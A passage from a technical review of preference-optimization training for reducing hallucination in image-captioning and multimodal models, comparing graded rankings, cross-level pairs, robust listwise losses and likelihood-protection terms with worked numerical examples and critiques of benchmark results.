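| Fourth | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moves the win rate by at most three points, while changing the chosen response moves it by more than ten. Of the four pairs that use the best response, the pair closest in quality has the lowest win rate. AMP's second narrowing, from A over C to B over C, resembles moving from second-best over worst to third-best over worst, which lowers the win rate by 4.2 points here.

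Improving the chosen response also widens the gap, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. They argue that a model trained with DPO mainly learns what good responses look like. The rejected response has to differ enough to provide a signal, but making it worse beyond that brings little benefit.

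This seems to conflict with delta learning, especially since both studies start from the same 8B model. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response stops mattering much once it matches the model's own. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues found a large effect on AlpacaEval, which estimates how much people would like a response, but in their constant-gap experiments the gains were only 0.7 to 3.1 points on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Geng and colleagues average over 11 benchmarks, most of which have right answers. Hallucination is arguably closer to what benchmarks with right answers measure, but neither study tests for it in descriptions of images.

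Clearer pairs also worked better in other text experiments. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), models trained on 5,000 pairs with a score gap of at least 3 reached 61.3% in the third step of an instruction-following test, compared with 59.8% for a gap of 2 and 59.4% for a gap of 1. The paper attributes this to less noise in the labels. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that filtering out overly difficult examples improved DPO.

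Difficulty depends on the prompt's complexity as well as the size of the gap. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a DPO model's win rate over its starting model was 22.2 points lower on complex prompts with close responses than on simple prompts with clearly different ones. For the same gap, prompt complexity alone changed the win rate by up to 15 points. In AMP's terms, telling S from A may be easy for a photograph of one motorhome and very hard for a crowded street.

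For images, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether choosing extremes helps. It compares three ways of pairing a 2-billion-parameter model's own responses to the same prompts. Before training, 8.3% of the objects the model described were not in the image. DPO reduced this to 7.9% when each pair combined the responses a reward model scored highest and lowest, and to 8.2% when the two responses were picked at random. Pairs from an automatic verifier did best, at 7.3%, but that set had 3,462 pairs and the others had about 2,000 each. The loss barely moved during training, from 0.69 to between 0.64 and 0.68, so a longer run might have shown larger differences between the three methods.

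## Cross-level comparisons and the number of levels

Cross-level pairs add no new information about the order of the captions, but they change which captions training compares and how often. With only adjacent pairs, S and C each appear in one comparison, and A and B each appear in two. With all six pairs, every caption appears in three. S wins all its comparisons and C loses all its own, so the extra weight falls mainly on the two ends of the ranking.

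The effect on a particular error depends on whether the errors are nested, as they are in the motorhome captions. An error that first appears k steps down a ranking of K levels is absent from k captions and present in K − k, so k(K − k) pairs contrast a caption without it and a caption with it. This gives three pairs for the wrong roof, four for the blue paint, and three for the third bicycle and the dog. Adjacent pairs contrast each of these errors exactly once, so here the cross-level pairs mostly repeat those contrasts.

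Real responses are rarely so tidy. Suppose instead that three models each make a different error, so that caption A has the bicycles on the roof, B has a blue motorhome and C has a dog. With adjacent pairs, S over A makes "roof" less probable and A over B makes it more probable, and at the start of training the two effects cancel. The same happens to "blue", so only "dog" becomes less probable overall. With the cross-level pairs added, caption B loses to both S and A and beats only C, so "blue" also becomes less probable. This is roughly the benefit Zhang and colleagues have in mind when they say the best response should be compared with more examples of hallucination. But caption A now wins two comparisons and loses one, so training at first makes "roof" more probable, and only the comparisons with S count against every error.

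### AMP's combined runs

To test the value of cross-level pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on adjacent pairs alone and then on every pair. The LLaVA-Bench column gives the score for detailed descriptions.

| Training pairs | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | MRHal-Bench hallucination rate (cumulative) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S over A | 2.61 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 74.9 |
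| S over A, A over B | 2.68 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 79.6 |
| All three pairs of S, A and B | 2.79 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 78.6 |
| S over A, A over B, B over C | 2.85 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 81.3 |
| All six pairs | 3.17 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 89.1 |

With three levels, adding the cross-level pair raises the MMHal-Bench score by 0.11 but barely changes the number of hallucinated answers, which goes from 41 to 42 out of 96. With four levels, adding the three cross-level pairs raises the score by 0.32 and reduces the number of hallucinated answers from 38 to 34.

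The standard error of a rate p on n questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{96}} = 0.05$$

so the difference between two independent rates would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is more than the five-point improvement. Both models answered the same questions, which probably makes the comparison more precise than this. Even so, four questions are too few to settle the matter. If the extra pairs had fixed four answers and spoiled none, a sign test would still give a p-value of 0.125. The score has a similar problem. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 2 on the scale from 0 to 6, each average has a standard error of 0.2.

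The results on the other benchmarks make it more likely that the improvement is real. On MRHal-Bench, which has about 314 answers, the hallucination rate fell from 24% to 20%, and the score for detailed descriptions rose by almost eight points. Only the LLaVA-Bench conversation score got worse, and it fell only from 90.2 to 89.7. Still, each row of the table comes from a single training run, so how much the results would change with a different random seed is unknown.

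Most of the reduction in hallucination comes from the adjacent pairs. Using all three adjacent pairs instead of only S over A cuts the number of hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench from 49 to 38, and adding the cross-level pairs removes another four. The cross-level pairs contribute more to the score, accounting for 0.32 of the total gain of 0.56.

It is also unclear whether the distance between the levels causes any of this. The last run has twice as many loss terms as the one before it. Its pairs include S three times instead of once, which also triples AMP's likelihood term for the best response. A fairer test would keep the number of pairs constant, for example by comparing a run on the three adjacent pairs with a run on S over A, S over B and S over C.

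Another problem with the three-level result is that Zhang and colleagues list the baseline as S over A and A over B in their results table, but as S over A and S over B in their discussion of the table. If the discussion is right, the pair they added was A over B, which is an adjacent comparison.

### From two levels to five

The same study varied the number of levels, using every pair each time.

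| Levels | Pairs | Sources of the responses | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | MRHal-Bench hallucination rate (cumulative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Reference, 34B | 2.69 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | Reference, 34B, 13B | 2.88 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 6 | Reference, 13B, 7B, 2B | 3.17 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 10 | Reference, 34B, 13B, 7B, 2B | 2.96 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Four levels gave the best result on every measure, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fifth introduces hidden noise. But the table does not isolate the effect of the number of levels, because the four-level set is the only one without the 34B model, and the number of pairs per prompt rises with the number of levels, from one to ten.

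Each row also shows only the best combination of models for that number of levels. If the reference answer always stays in, there are four possible combinations for two levels, six for three, four for four, and one for five, so the five-level result could not benefit from selection. If chance alone gave the scores a standard deviation of 0.2, picking the best of four would add about 0.2 on average, nearly the whole gap between four levels and five. The actual gain from selection is probably smaller, since the three two-level combinations with published scores range only from 2.50 to 2.69.

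The runs on combined pairs allow a better comparison because each step adds one model and removes none. The reference answer and the 13B model's response give a score of 2.61. Adding the 7B model raises the score to 2.79, then adding the 2B model raises it to 3.17, and finally adding the 34B model lowers it to 2.96. The largest gain comes from adding the weakest model, whose responses extend the ranking downwards. The score drops when a strong model's responses enter near the top and narrow the gap between the reference answer and the next level.

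This fits poorly with AMP's first hypothesis. If narrower gaps between neighbours help, the 34B model's responses should have been useful, as they were with only two levels. The second hypothesis fits better, since the 2B model presumably supplies the most varied hallucinations. But the differences are again only a few questions, with 34 hallucinated answers for four levels and 39 for five.

Noise could explain the drop only if the fifth level adds pairs that are less reliable than the rest. If every comparison has the same 13% chance of being wrong, going from four levels to five raises the expected number of wrong pairs from 0.8 to 1.3, but their share stays the same because the number of correct pairs grows in proportion. Lower reliability is plausible for the pair from the 34B and 13B models, which write responses of similar quality, although the three-level set contains the same pair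 and did reasonably well.

### HSCR: separating the best response from the rest

Medical images offer a version of the equal-numbers test. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HSCR*, trained LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical relative of LLaVA, on one correct response and three ranked wrong ones. HSCR stands for hierarchical self-contrastive rewarding. Its loss has two parts. The explicit part compares the correct response with each wrong one, and the implicit part compares the wrong ones with each other:

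$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{explicit}} = \ell(S,A)+\ell(S,B)+\ell(S,C)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{implicit}} = \ell(A,B)+\ell(A,C)+\ell(B,C)$$

The sum of HSCR's explicit and implicit parts is the all-pairs loss for four levels, so HSCR uses the same six comparisons as AMP but omits AMP's likelihood term. AMP groups the comparisons by the distance between levels, whereas HSCR groups them by whether they include the correct response. On the first update, the explicit part lowers the log-probabilities of all three wrong responses equally, while the implicit part raises that of A and lowers that of C.

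The wrong responses come from the model itself. Jiang and colleagues take a correct answer from the model's instruction-tuning data and delete 70% of the vectors that represent the image. They then find the ten tokens whose scores change the most, since these depend most heavily on the picture. The following formula combines the token scores with the full image and with the damaged one:

$$\text{contrast score} = 1.9 \times \text{score with full image} - 0.9 \times \text{score with damaged image}$$

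Suppose the model gives "white" a score of 6 and "blue" a score of 4 for the motorhome, and that these scores change to 4 and 4.5 when most of the image is removed. The contrast score is then 7.8 for "white" and 3.55 for "blue". A low contrast score marks a word that the model might produce from learned associations, without support from the image. The method replaces the sensitive tokens with such words, and different replacements yield several wrong answers.

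A text-similarity measure then ranks these answers by how close they are to the correct one. Jiang and colleagues keep three whose similarities differ by at least 0.1, which excludes near-ties. However, this ranking could place a dangerous error near the top, because it reflects similarity of wording rather than severity. For example, "There is a fracture" and "There is no fracture" differ by a single word.

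The whole procedure used only 2,000 training examples. The table shows results on three sets of medical questions about images. It gives accuracy for closed (yes/no) questions and recall, or how much of the correct answer the response contains, for open questions.

| Training | RAD-VQA open | RAD-VQA closed | SLAKE open | SLAKE closed | PathVQA open | PathVQA closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
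| None | 32.3 | 56.6 | 42.5 | 56.5 | 10.0 | 59.8 |
| Explicit pairs | 33.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 10.5 | 60.1 |
| Implicit pairs | 34.1 | 57.7 | 44.0 | 60.3 | 11.2 | 62.1 |
| Both | 35.9 | 60.1 | 45.3 | 63.5 | 12.4 | 64.2 |

Both halves have three pairs, so the number of loss terms can't explain the difference between them. The implicit pairs did better on five of the six measures and raised the average from 42.9 to 44.9, compared with 43.9 for the explicit pairs. This is surprising, because in the implicit runs the model never trains on a correct answer. The result resembles AMP's for B over C, and the explanation from delta learning may apply too, since the less wrong answer keeps more of the correct content.

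Using both halves raised the average to 46.9, a gain of 4.0 points, which is more than the two separate gains added together. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of comparison complement each other. That may be right, but the combined run again has twice as many pairs as either half. The split also doesn't isolate cross-level comparisons, since two of the three explicit pairs and one of the three implicit pairs are cross-level. If anything, the better result for the implicit half favours narrow gaps.

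How the rejected responses are made matters about as much as the comparisons. Removing 70% of the pixels from the original image, instead of 70% of the image vectors, reduced the average from 46.9 to 43.6. Removing 30% of the vectors instead of 70% reduced it to 44.3. LiPO, a ranking method originally developed for text, averaged 43.3 with rejected responses that differed much more from the correct ones. A loss that uses a full ranking therefore doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

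Jiang and colleagues also compared their data with preferences generated by GPT-4o, which averaged 43.3. They describe this as a test with a single rejected response, but the scores they give for HSCR are identical to those of the full method. The comparison may therefore mix the effect of the data with the effect of the additional levels.

In another experiment, they edited medical captions by hand to create rejected responses of varying quality, then trained the model on the resulting pairs. Performance on PathVQA showed no clear relationship to the quality of the rejected caption, which counts against a simple link between quality gaps and learning.

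HSCR also improved longer responses. GPT-4's grades for detailed descriptions of medical images rose from 42.5 to 52.9 out of 100, but those for conversations rose only from 58.6 to 59.4. On everyday photographs, LLaVA-v1.5-7B had an AMBER hallucination rate of 36.4% before training, 34.5% after DPO and 25.1% after HSCR. Coverage fell from 51.0% to 49.1% with DPO but rose to 55.5% with HSCR, so HSCR did not reduce hallucination simply by making the model say less. The medical model was still far from reliable, and GPT-4o beat it on all six question-answering measures without this training.

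### Longer lists of images and captions

Two other studies varied the length of the ranking. Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025), in *LPOI*, ranked images instead of responses, using a mask to hide more of an important object in each successive image. They trained Idefics2-8B, an open multimodal model, on lists of three, four and five images.

| List length | Object HalBench CHAIR_S | Object HalBench CHAIR_I | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER Hal |
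|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.3% | 4.2% | 2.62 | 0.43 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 5.1% | 2.86 | 0.36 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.86 | 0.36 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 3.6% | 2.88 | 0.36 | 5.7% |

On Object HalBench, longer lists did better, but only the list of five beat the untrained model. On MMHal-Bench, list length made no difference to the hallucination rate. On AMBER, lengthening the list from three images to four helped, but adding a fifth did not.

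Pesaran zadeh and colleagues suggest that longer lists help the model learn finer distinctions. Their design suits this idea better than AMP's, because the first image is always complete and the last always hides the whole object. Extra images only make the steps smaller, from 50% of the object in a list of three to 25% in a list of five.

The evidence is weak, however. CHAIR_S values of 7.3% and 5.3% correspond to 22 and 16 of the 300 descriptions, and each has a standard error of more than one percentage point. In an experiment with half as much training data, training on lists of three images gave a CHAIR_S of 5.7%. Halving the data seemed to help almost as much as adding two images to the list, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

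Training on longer lists also takes more time. One pass through 5,000 examples took 2.2 hours with ordinary DPO, 4.5 hours with three images and 6.2 hours with five. Most of the extra time comes from using images at all, and each additional image adds less than an hour. When Pesaran zadeh and colleagues gave each method 20 hours, training with five images still did better than DPO on MMHal-Bench, with a hallucination rate of 38% compared with 51%. In that time, DPO made nine passes through the data and training with five images made about three, so overtraining may have made DPO look worse.

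Blume and colleagues found that performance generally rose for both PerceptionLM and Qwen2.5-VL as they used more video captions from each chain, and they suggest testing even longer chains. This is consistent with AMP's decline at five levels, because a longer chain extends the ranking downwards, as the 2B model's responses did in AMP, and the order of its captions is more reliable. However, as with the comparison of losses, the benefit may come from the extra text alone.

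### Training with rankings that may be wrong

If noise limits the useful number of levels, one option is to make the loss less sensitive to mistakes. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Plackett-Luce loss, with experiments on text. Training minimises the worst loss that an adversary could cause by moving a share ρ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other rankings of the same responses.

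The average loss is highest when the adversary moves the whole share to the single ranking with the highest loss. Write τ for the recorded ranking. The robust loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\tau) + \rho\,\max_{\tau'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\tau')$$

The worst ranking always sorts the responses by implicit reward, from lowest to highest, so finding it doesn't require searching through the possible orders, whose number grows quickly with the number of responses. The rewards that the Plackett-Luce loss subtracts have the same sum in any order, so the loss depends only on the total e^u of the remaining responses at each stage. These totals are largest when high-reward responses stay in the pool for as long as possible.

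Suppose the rewards of S, A, B and C are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The correct ranking has a loss of 1.80, and the worst ranking, which starts with C and ends with S, has a loss of 5.49. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 1.80 + 0.05 × 5.49 = 1.99.

With two responses, when the model already agrees with the label by a margin m, the usual gradient weight is σ(−m). The robust loss subtracts ρ from this weight, so the gradient reaches zero when σ(−m) = ρ, which stops the model from becoming too confident. For ρ = 0.05, the margin at that point is about 2.9, the same margin at which ordinary DPO settles when 5% of the labels are wrong.

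The correction doesn't detect which rankings are wrong. If the model's order is exactly the reverse of the recorded one, the recorded ranking is already the worst case, and the correction disappears. So a mislabelled example that the model had correctly learned to reject would still have its full effect on training.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a text dataset with four responses per prompt, after deliberately damaging the training rankings. Near-tie damage swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and top-rank damage moves a lower response into first place. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well each trained model ranked unseen responses.

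| Damage to the training rankings | Qwen3-0.6B: DPO | Qwen3-0.6B: Plackett-Luce | Qwen3-0.6B: robust, ρ = 0.05 | Qwen3-8B: DPO | Qwen3-8B: Plackett-Luce | Qwen3-8B: robust, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Near-tie, 40% of rankings | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Near-tie, all rankings | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
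| Top-rank, 40% of rankings | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Top-rank, all rankings | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust loss slightly lowers performance when the rankings are clean and improves it by 0.005 to 0.018 when they are moderately damaged. Its clearest advantage is in the last row, where every ranking has the wrong response in first place, which is unlikely in practice. The loss is also sensitive to ρ. With ρ = 0.10, it did worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce in most of the damaged conditions for these two models, and large values of ρ ruined the ranking altogether.

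For anyone building graded data, the comparison of two kinds of ranking error is more useful than the method itself. Swapping the closest neighbours in every ranking lowered Plackett-Luce's result for the 8B model from 0.362 to 0.322, while putting the wrong response first in every ranking lowered it to 0.103. If the same holds for images, mistakes in ordering the 13B and 34B models' responses should do only modest harm, and hallucinations in a reference answer would do more. This makes noise in the ordering of those two models' responses a weaker explanation for AMP's decline at five levels.

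Wu and colleagues also compared lists of two and four responses in a setting where the model generates its own candidates and a reward model ranks them. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' responses against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Responses per prompt | Loss | Qwen3-0.6B win rate | Qwen3-8B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | Ordinary | 5.9% | 23.8% |
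| 2 | Best robust setting | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| 4 | Best robust setting | 10.5% | 28.9% |

With the ordinary loss, going from two responses to four lowered the win rate for both models. With the robust loss, four responses did better than two. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that robustness makes longer lists more reliable, but the lead is only 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger, and the robust loss also helped with just two responses. In these runs, protecting against ranking mistakes raised the win rate more than doubling the number of responses did.

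## Keeping the best response probable

The all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses depend only on differences between implicit rewards, so both can fall while every caption in the ranking, including the best, becomes less probable.

### A better ranking with lower probabilities

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of caption S by 5, A by 15, B by 25 and C by 35. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards fall from 0 to −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5. The captions are in the right order with a margin of 1 between neighbours, so the all-pairs loss drops from 4.16 to 1.24 and the Plackett-Luce loss from 3.18 to 1.16. Yet S is about 150 times less probable than before. If the log-probabilities had instead risen by 35, 25, 15 and 5, each loss would have dropped by the same amount, because adding the same number to all four rewards changes neither loss.

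The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so any probability the ranked captions lose goes to other responses. This is harmless if those responses are accurate paraphrases, such as "Two bicycles hang on the back of a white motorhome", but the loss function does not control which responses gain probability.

When Zhang and colleagues trained AMP, the loss decreased normally, but the model sometimes repeated the same words or phrases. They found that the good and bad responses were both becoming less probable, with the bad ones falling faster. Their data may have made it easy for the lost probability to shift to repetitive text. They generated the lower-ranked responses with a setting that discourages repetition, so the ranking probably contained few repetitive responses for training to make less probable.

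The effect is common. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, DPO typically lowers the probability of rejected responses rather than raising that of chosen ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *MDPO* that the probability of the chosen response often falls during DPO training of multimodal models. Their method, usually written mDPO, is unrelated to the AMP loss that Zhang and colleagues call by the same name.

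### Why the best response falls

Caption S can become less probable even though every loss discussed so far pushes its probability up. The captions share the model's parameters, so lowering the probability of one caption can also lower that of another.

Take one pair, and let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change in proportion to

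$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

The chosen response becomes less probable if g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². For example, if g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, then g_w · g_l is 1.6. The log-probability of the chosen response changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and that of the rejected response by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both fall, but the margin between them grows by 1.8, so the loss goes down.

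The chosen response becomes less probable when the cosine similarity between the two gradients exceeds the ratio of their lengths, ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖. Near-identical responses have a similarity close to 1, so this can happen even if the rejected response's gradient is only slightly longer. It is likely to be longer if the response's errors are words to which the model assigns low probability, since such words produce larger gradients. However, near-identical responses also leave a smaller difference g_w − g_l, so each step changes the model less.

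Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement and reach a similar condition for text models. Their score for spotting risky pairs has the same form, but uses sums of the model's internal vectors instead of gradients. The probability that the chosen response loses can go to responses with the opposite meaning. In one example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest scores largely prevented this drop.

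*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) found that the fall is especially common when the two responses differ by only a few words, and attributed this to the words after the first difference. Captions A and B of the motorhome are identical except for "white" and "blue". Suppose the model gives "motorhome" a probability of 0.8 after "A white" and 0.6 after "A blue". Training on the pair then pushes the model's score for "motorhome" up by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in caption A and down by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in caption B. If the two contexts are so similar that any update affects both about equally, the net push is −0.2. The model becomes less likely to write "motorhome", although both captions use the word correctly. Another ten words follow it, and small losses on each could outweigh the gain on "white".

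By this argument, S over A is a safe pair even though its responses are just as similar, because "back" and "roof" come at the very end. So the danger depends on where the error is as well as how similar the responses are. In a long caption, most errors will have plenty of shared text after them.

Caption chains consist of such captions, and Blume and colleagues found that their models' ability to generate text collapsed without a correction. But the problem does not require near-identical responses. AMP's responses and the pairs Wang and colleagues used come from different models, with no constraint on wording. Geng and colleagues also saw both probabilities fall on text when the two responses were much better than the model's own. None of these studies measured how the fall varies with similarity in a multimodal model, so it is unclear how much graded data add to the problem.

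### AMP's likelihood term

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to add the log-probability ratio of the best response to every pair that contains it. They leave the other pairs alone, because the same term would also make the model imitate captions A and B, errors included. For K levels, S appears in K − 1 pairs. With the sign corrected, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AMP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} - (K-1)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(S \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S \mid x)}$$

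The reference model is frozen, so its probability doesn't affect the gradient of the extra term. That gradient is therefore K − 1 times the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the best response.

This term is much stronger than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues put it outside the logistic function and do not multiply it by β. This table shows the push on each caption's log-probability at the start of training with β = 0.1. Unlike those in the earlier tables, these values are not divided by β.

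| Source of the push | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference terms | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Likelihood term | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For S, the likelihood term starts out 20 times as strong as the preference terms. The imbalance grows during training because a preference term's gradient shrinks as its margin grows, while the likelihood term's gradient doesn't depend on the margin. When a pair reaches a margin of 3, the ratio for that pair is about 210 to 1. The likelihood term loses its effect only as the model comes close to reproducing the reference answer word for word, and AMP's training makes four passes through its 11,000 examples.

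The term grows with the number of levels, from 1 for two levels to 4 for five. But the initial preference push on S grows at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays at 20, and adding levels does not by itself make AMP more of an imitation method.

The ratio depends on β, which the paper does not give. It starts at 2/β, so β = 0.5 would reduce it to 4, and the two pushes would be equal only at β = 2. The implementation may also weight the term differently from the printed equation, which has a sign error elsewhere.

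Some of AMP's other results are hard to reconcile with the equation as written, which describes fine-tuning on reference answers with a small preference correction. Correcting the order of the responses raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.79 to 3.17, although the reference answer was ranked first in both runs. Adding the 7B and 2B models' responses to the ranking also raised the score with the same reference answers. If nearly all of the improvement came from imitating the reference answers, neither change should have had much effect. Either the preference terms have more influence than their initial gradients suggest, or the weight Zhang and colleagues actually used was smaller.

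Imitation could still explain part of AMP's improvement over the untrained model, such as the rise from 2.01 to 2.50 after training only on pairs that prefer S to B. It could also explain why the single-pair runs with S as the chosen response (2.50 and 2.61) scored higher than those with A or B (2.33 and 2.45), if those runs included the term. Zhang and colleagues report no run without the term, and no run that only fine-tunes on the reference answers. Other studies provide conflicting evidence about what such a run would show. Fine-tuning alone cut AMBER hallucinations by a third in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where many of the training responses were corrected versions of the model's own. However, it increased hallucination when Yu and colleagues used long descriptions from GPT-4V.

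A comparison with two existing ranking losses for text models doesn't isolate the likelihood term either. With AMP's data, those losses scored 2.96 and 3.01 on MMHal-Bench, with hallucination rates of 41% and 38%. AMP's own loss scored 3.17, with a rate of 35%. Zhang and colleagues credit both the likelihood term and the use of separate pairs, such as S over A and S over B, where the other losses compare S with all the lower responses at once. AMP's loss differs from the others in both respects, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The gap in hallucination rate between AMP's loss and the better of the other two is also only about three questions.

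A strong likelihood term is a disadvantage if the reference answers are poor. Zhang and colleagues say that the quality of these answers limits the trained model, and that the answers tend to be faithful but not very helpful. A model that learns mainly by imitation will pick up both traits.

### Weaker ways to protect the best response

Pal and colleagues' own remedy, DPO-Positive, does nothing until the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

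$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-u(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

Cerebras, an AI hardware company, offers this loss in a software library with a default penalty weight λ of 5. At that setting, once the chosen response's probability has fallen, the loss pushes it up six times as strongly as ordinary DPO would with the same margin inside the logistic function.

mDPO instead adds an anchor loss, which pushes the implicit reward of the chosen response above a fixed value δ:

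$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(u(y_w)-\delta\big)$$

Wang and colleagues set δ to 0 and β to 0.1. In effect, the anchor is an extra comparison against an imaginary response whose reward is always 0. Its initial push is as strong as a single preference pair's, and it weakens as the chosen response becomes more probable. AMP's term starts 20 times stronger and doesn't weaken in this way.

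Blume and colleagues use a third option, which adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct caption with a weight of 0.1. This next-token loss usually averages over the tokens in the response. For a caption of 100 tokens, its push on the log-probability of the whole caption would then be 0.001, compared with 0.15 from a DPO pair at the start of training with their β of 0.3. Relative to the preference push, that is 3,000 times weaker than AMP's term, or 30 times weaker if their loss sums over tokens instead. Even the averaged loss becomes relevant later in training, because the preference push shrinks as the margin grows and the push from this loss does not. At a margin of 5, it is half as strong as the preference push.

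These methods treat the outcome in the opening example differently. The log-probability of S has fallen by 5 and that of B by 25, with β = 0.1. The table gives the change in each method's loss for the pair S over B since the start of training.

| Loss | Change |
|---|---|
| DPO | −0.57 |
| DPO with next-token loss (weight 0.1, average over 100 tokens) | −0.56 |
| DPO with anchor | −0.29 |
| DPO-Positive (λ = 5) | +0.28 |
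| DPO with AMP's likelihood term | +4.43 |

Only DPO-Positive and AMP's term give this outcome a higher loss than not training at all. The anchor pushes the chosen response's reward up, and at this point its push on S is about five times that of the preference term. But the total loss can still fall while the reward is negative, so Wang and colleagues overstate the effect when they say the anchor forces the reward to be positive.

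### Evidence for the weaker methods

In the caption-chain study, the next-token loss prevented the collapse despite its small weight. All four preference methods (DPO, best against the rest, Plackett-Luce and the hinge loss) included it, so it cannot explain the differences between them. The study also includes models fine-tuned by imitation alone, a comparison missing from AMP. Imitation alone did not produce PerceptionLM's gain in relevance on PE-Video, but it accounts for most of Qwen2.5-VL's.

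Wang and colleagues tested the anchor on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open multimodal model, with 10,000 pairs from the Silkie data. The image comparison in the table is mDPO's other addition, which contrasts the full image with a cropped one.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
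| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

Adding the anchor to plain DPO removes about three hallucinated answers out of 96 and 12 hallucinated descriptions out of 300, which could be chance. Adding it when the image comparison is already in use removes about six answers and 22 descriptions. The effect may be larger there because the image comparison makes the chosen response less probable for the cropped image and some of this carries over to the full image, which would give the anchor a larger drop to reverse.

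Wang and colleagues also tried to hold the reward of the rejected response below zero with a second anchor. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 42% to 39%, but CHAIR_S rose from 27.0% to 29.3%. The second anchor therefore brought no clear improvement, which makes sense if the rewards of rejected responses fall anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that other uses may call for several anchors with different values. Graded data would be a natural case, with a high value for S, a lower one for A and negative ones for B and C. These anchors would set the level of the captions' rewards as well as their order, but Wang and colleagues experimented only with pairs.

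LPOI, which ranks progressively masked images, uses mDPO's anchor unchanged. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues removed parts of LPOI's loss in an experiment that used Idefics2-8B, 5,000 training examples and lists of three images.

| Parts of the loss | Object HalBench CHAIR_S | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.3% | 2.62 | 43% | 7.6% |
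| Image ranking | 6.0% | 2.50 | 45% | 7.5% |
| Image ranking and anchor | 7.7% | 2.56 | 44% | 7.4% |
| Image ranking, anchor and text DPO | 5.7% | 2.74 | 40% | 6.4% |

The anchor has almost no effect here. It removes one hallucinated answer on MMHal-Bench and about one on AMBER, and adds five hallucinated descriptions on Object HalBench. This counts against the idea that an anchor is useful because of image comparisons, although Idefics2-8B already hallucinated so rarely on two of the three benchmarks that there was little to gain. The text DPO loss, the only part that uses the rejected responses, improves every measure.

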